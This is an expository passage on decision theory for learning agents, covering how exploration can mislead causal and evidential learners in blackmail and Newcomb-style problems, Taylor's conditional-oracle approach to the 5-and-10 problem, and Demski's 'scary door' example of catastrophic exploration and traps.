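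Paying occasionally to see what happens can mislead the refuser. Suppose his program pays in 1% of rounds, chosen in a way the researcher can foresee. Letters will then arrive in about 1.4% of rounds. When he pays, there is no scandal and he loses $100 million, and when he refuses, he loses $150 million. If he compares only the rounds with letters, he will conclude that paying saves $50 million and start paying every time. Demski proved that one idealised causal learner, which judges acts by how they turned out when it was exploring, learns to pay a perfect blackmailer.

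Exploration makes the learner much poorer here because it gives accurate information about the wrong rounds, those with letters. If the learner also counted the rounds without letters, it would find scandals in 0.4% of rounds whatever it did, and would have no reason to draw an arrow from payment to scandal. Demski thinks the problem calls for choosing a policy before any letter arrives, so he is reluctant to treat it as a counterexample to the claim that CDT and EDT agree.

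In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski finds the same gap in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The learner sees a full box only in rounds where it will leave the smaller prize, so it can believe anything about what would happen if it took both. A designer can make it one-box by giving it the initial belief that two-boxing would be a catastrophe, or two-box by giving it the opposite belief. Demski suggests that the learner could instead work out what its own program would do on seeing a full box and check what it wins in rounds where the answer is "take both", which would give it evidence about an act it never performs. He hadn't turned this into a working method, and he no longer endorses the direction the post takes.

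### Exploration and the scary door

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lets an agent imagine exploring instead of actually exploring. It defines the expectation for an act of probability zero as the limit of the act's conditional expectations under a series of policies that give it smaller and smaller positive probabilities. In the title's problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. If it is certain it will take the $5, it has no defined conditional expectation for taking the $10, and so might believe that the $10 is worthless. The limit gives the right answer without the agent ever having to take the $5 as an experiment.

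That works because the agent already knows what both options pay. In Newcomb's problem, the limit depends on the predictor, so the agent has to know which predictor it faces before it can calculate the limit. As the probability of one-boxing approaches zero, the expected payoff conditional on one-boxing stays at $990,000 if the predictor foresees 99% of draws, but falls to zero if the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability as the agent one-boxes.

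Rare acts can also be misleading when they do occur. Suppose the agent in the cosmic-ray example explores the right path once in a billion rounds, and a ray sends it there once in a million. Rays then account for 99.9% of its visits to the right path, so its record reflects the effects of rays rather than those of the path. If it explored once in 1,000 rounds, rays would account for only about 0.1% of its visits. The agent therefore has to explore an act more often than accidents cause it, which lowers its reward when the act is a poor one.

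Demski's *scary door* example shows how much harm exploration can do. An agent believes that doors of a certain red might conceal monsters that would destroy the universe if disturbed. It can't find out without opening one, and if the doors are safe, opening them would sometimes be useful. If the agent opens such a door at random in 1% of rounds, it has a 63% chance of having opened one after 100 rounds and a 99% chance after 460, and if there are monsters, this exploration destroys the universe. An agent that never opens one of these doors avoids that risk but may miss a benefit forever.

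Demski later proposed exploring only when the information seems worth the risk. Suppose opening the doors would bring a total benefit of 1,000 if they are safe and a loss of a billion if they are not. The agent should open one only if it puts the chance of monsters below about one in a million. An agent that starts at one in ten million will open a door and, if it survives, learn that the door was safe. An agent that starts at one in ten thousand will leave the doors shut, so it will never revise its estimate.

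Proofs that a learner will eventually choose well therefore usually assume that the environment contains no traps, or mistakes the learner can't recover from. The learner can't test that assumption safely. It has to rely on its initial beliefs, or on what it has learned about other options and has some reason to think applies to the untried one.
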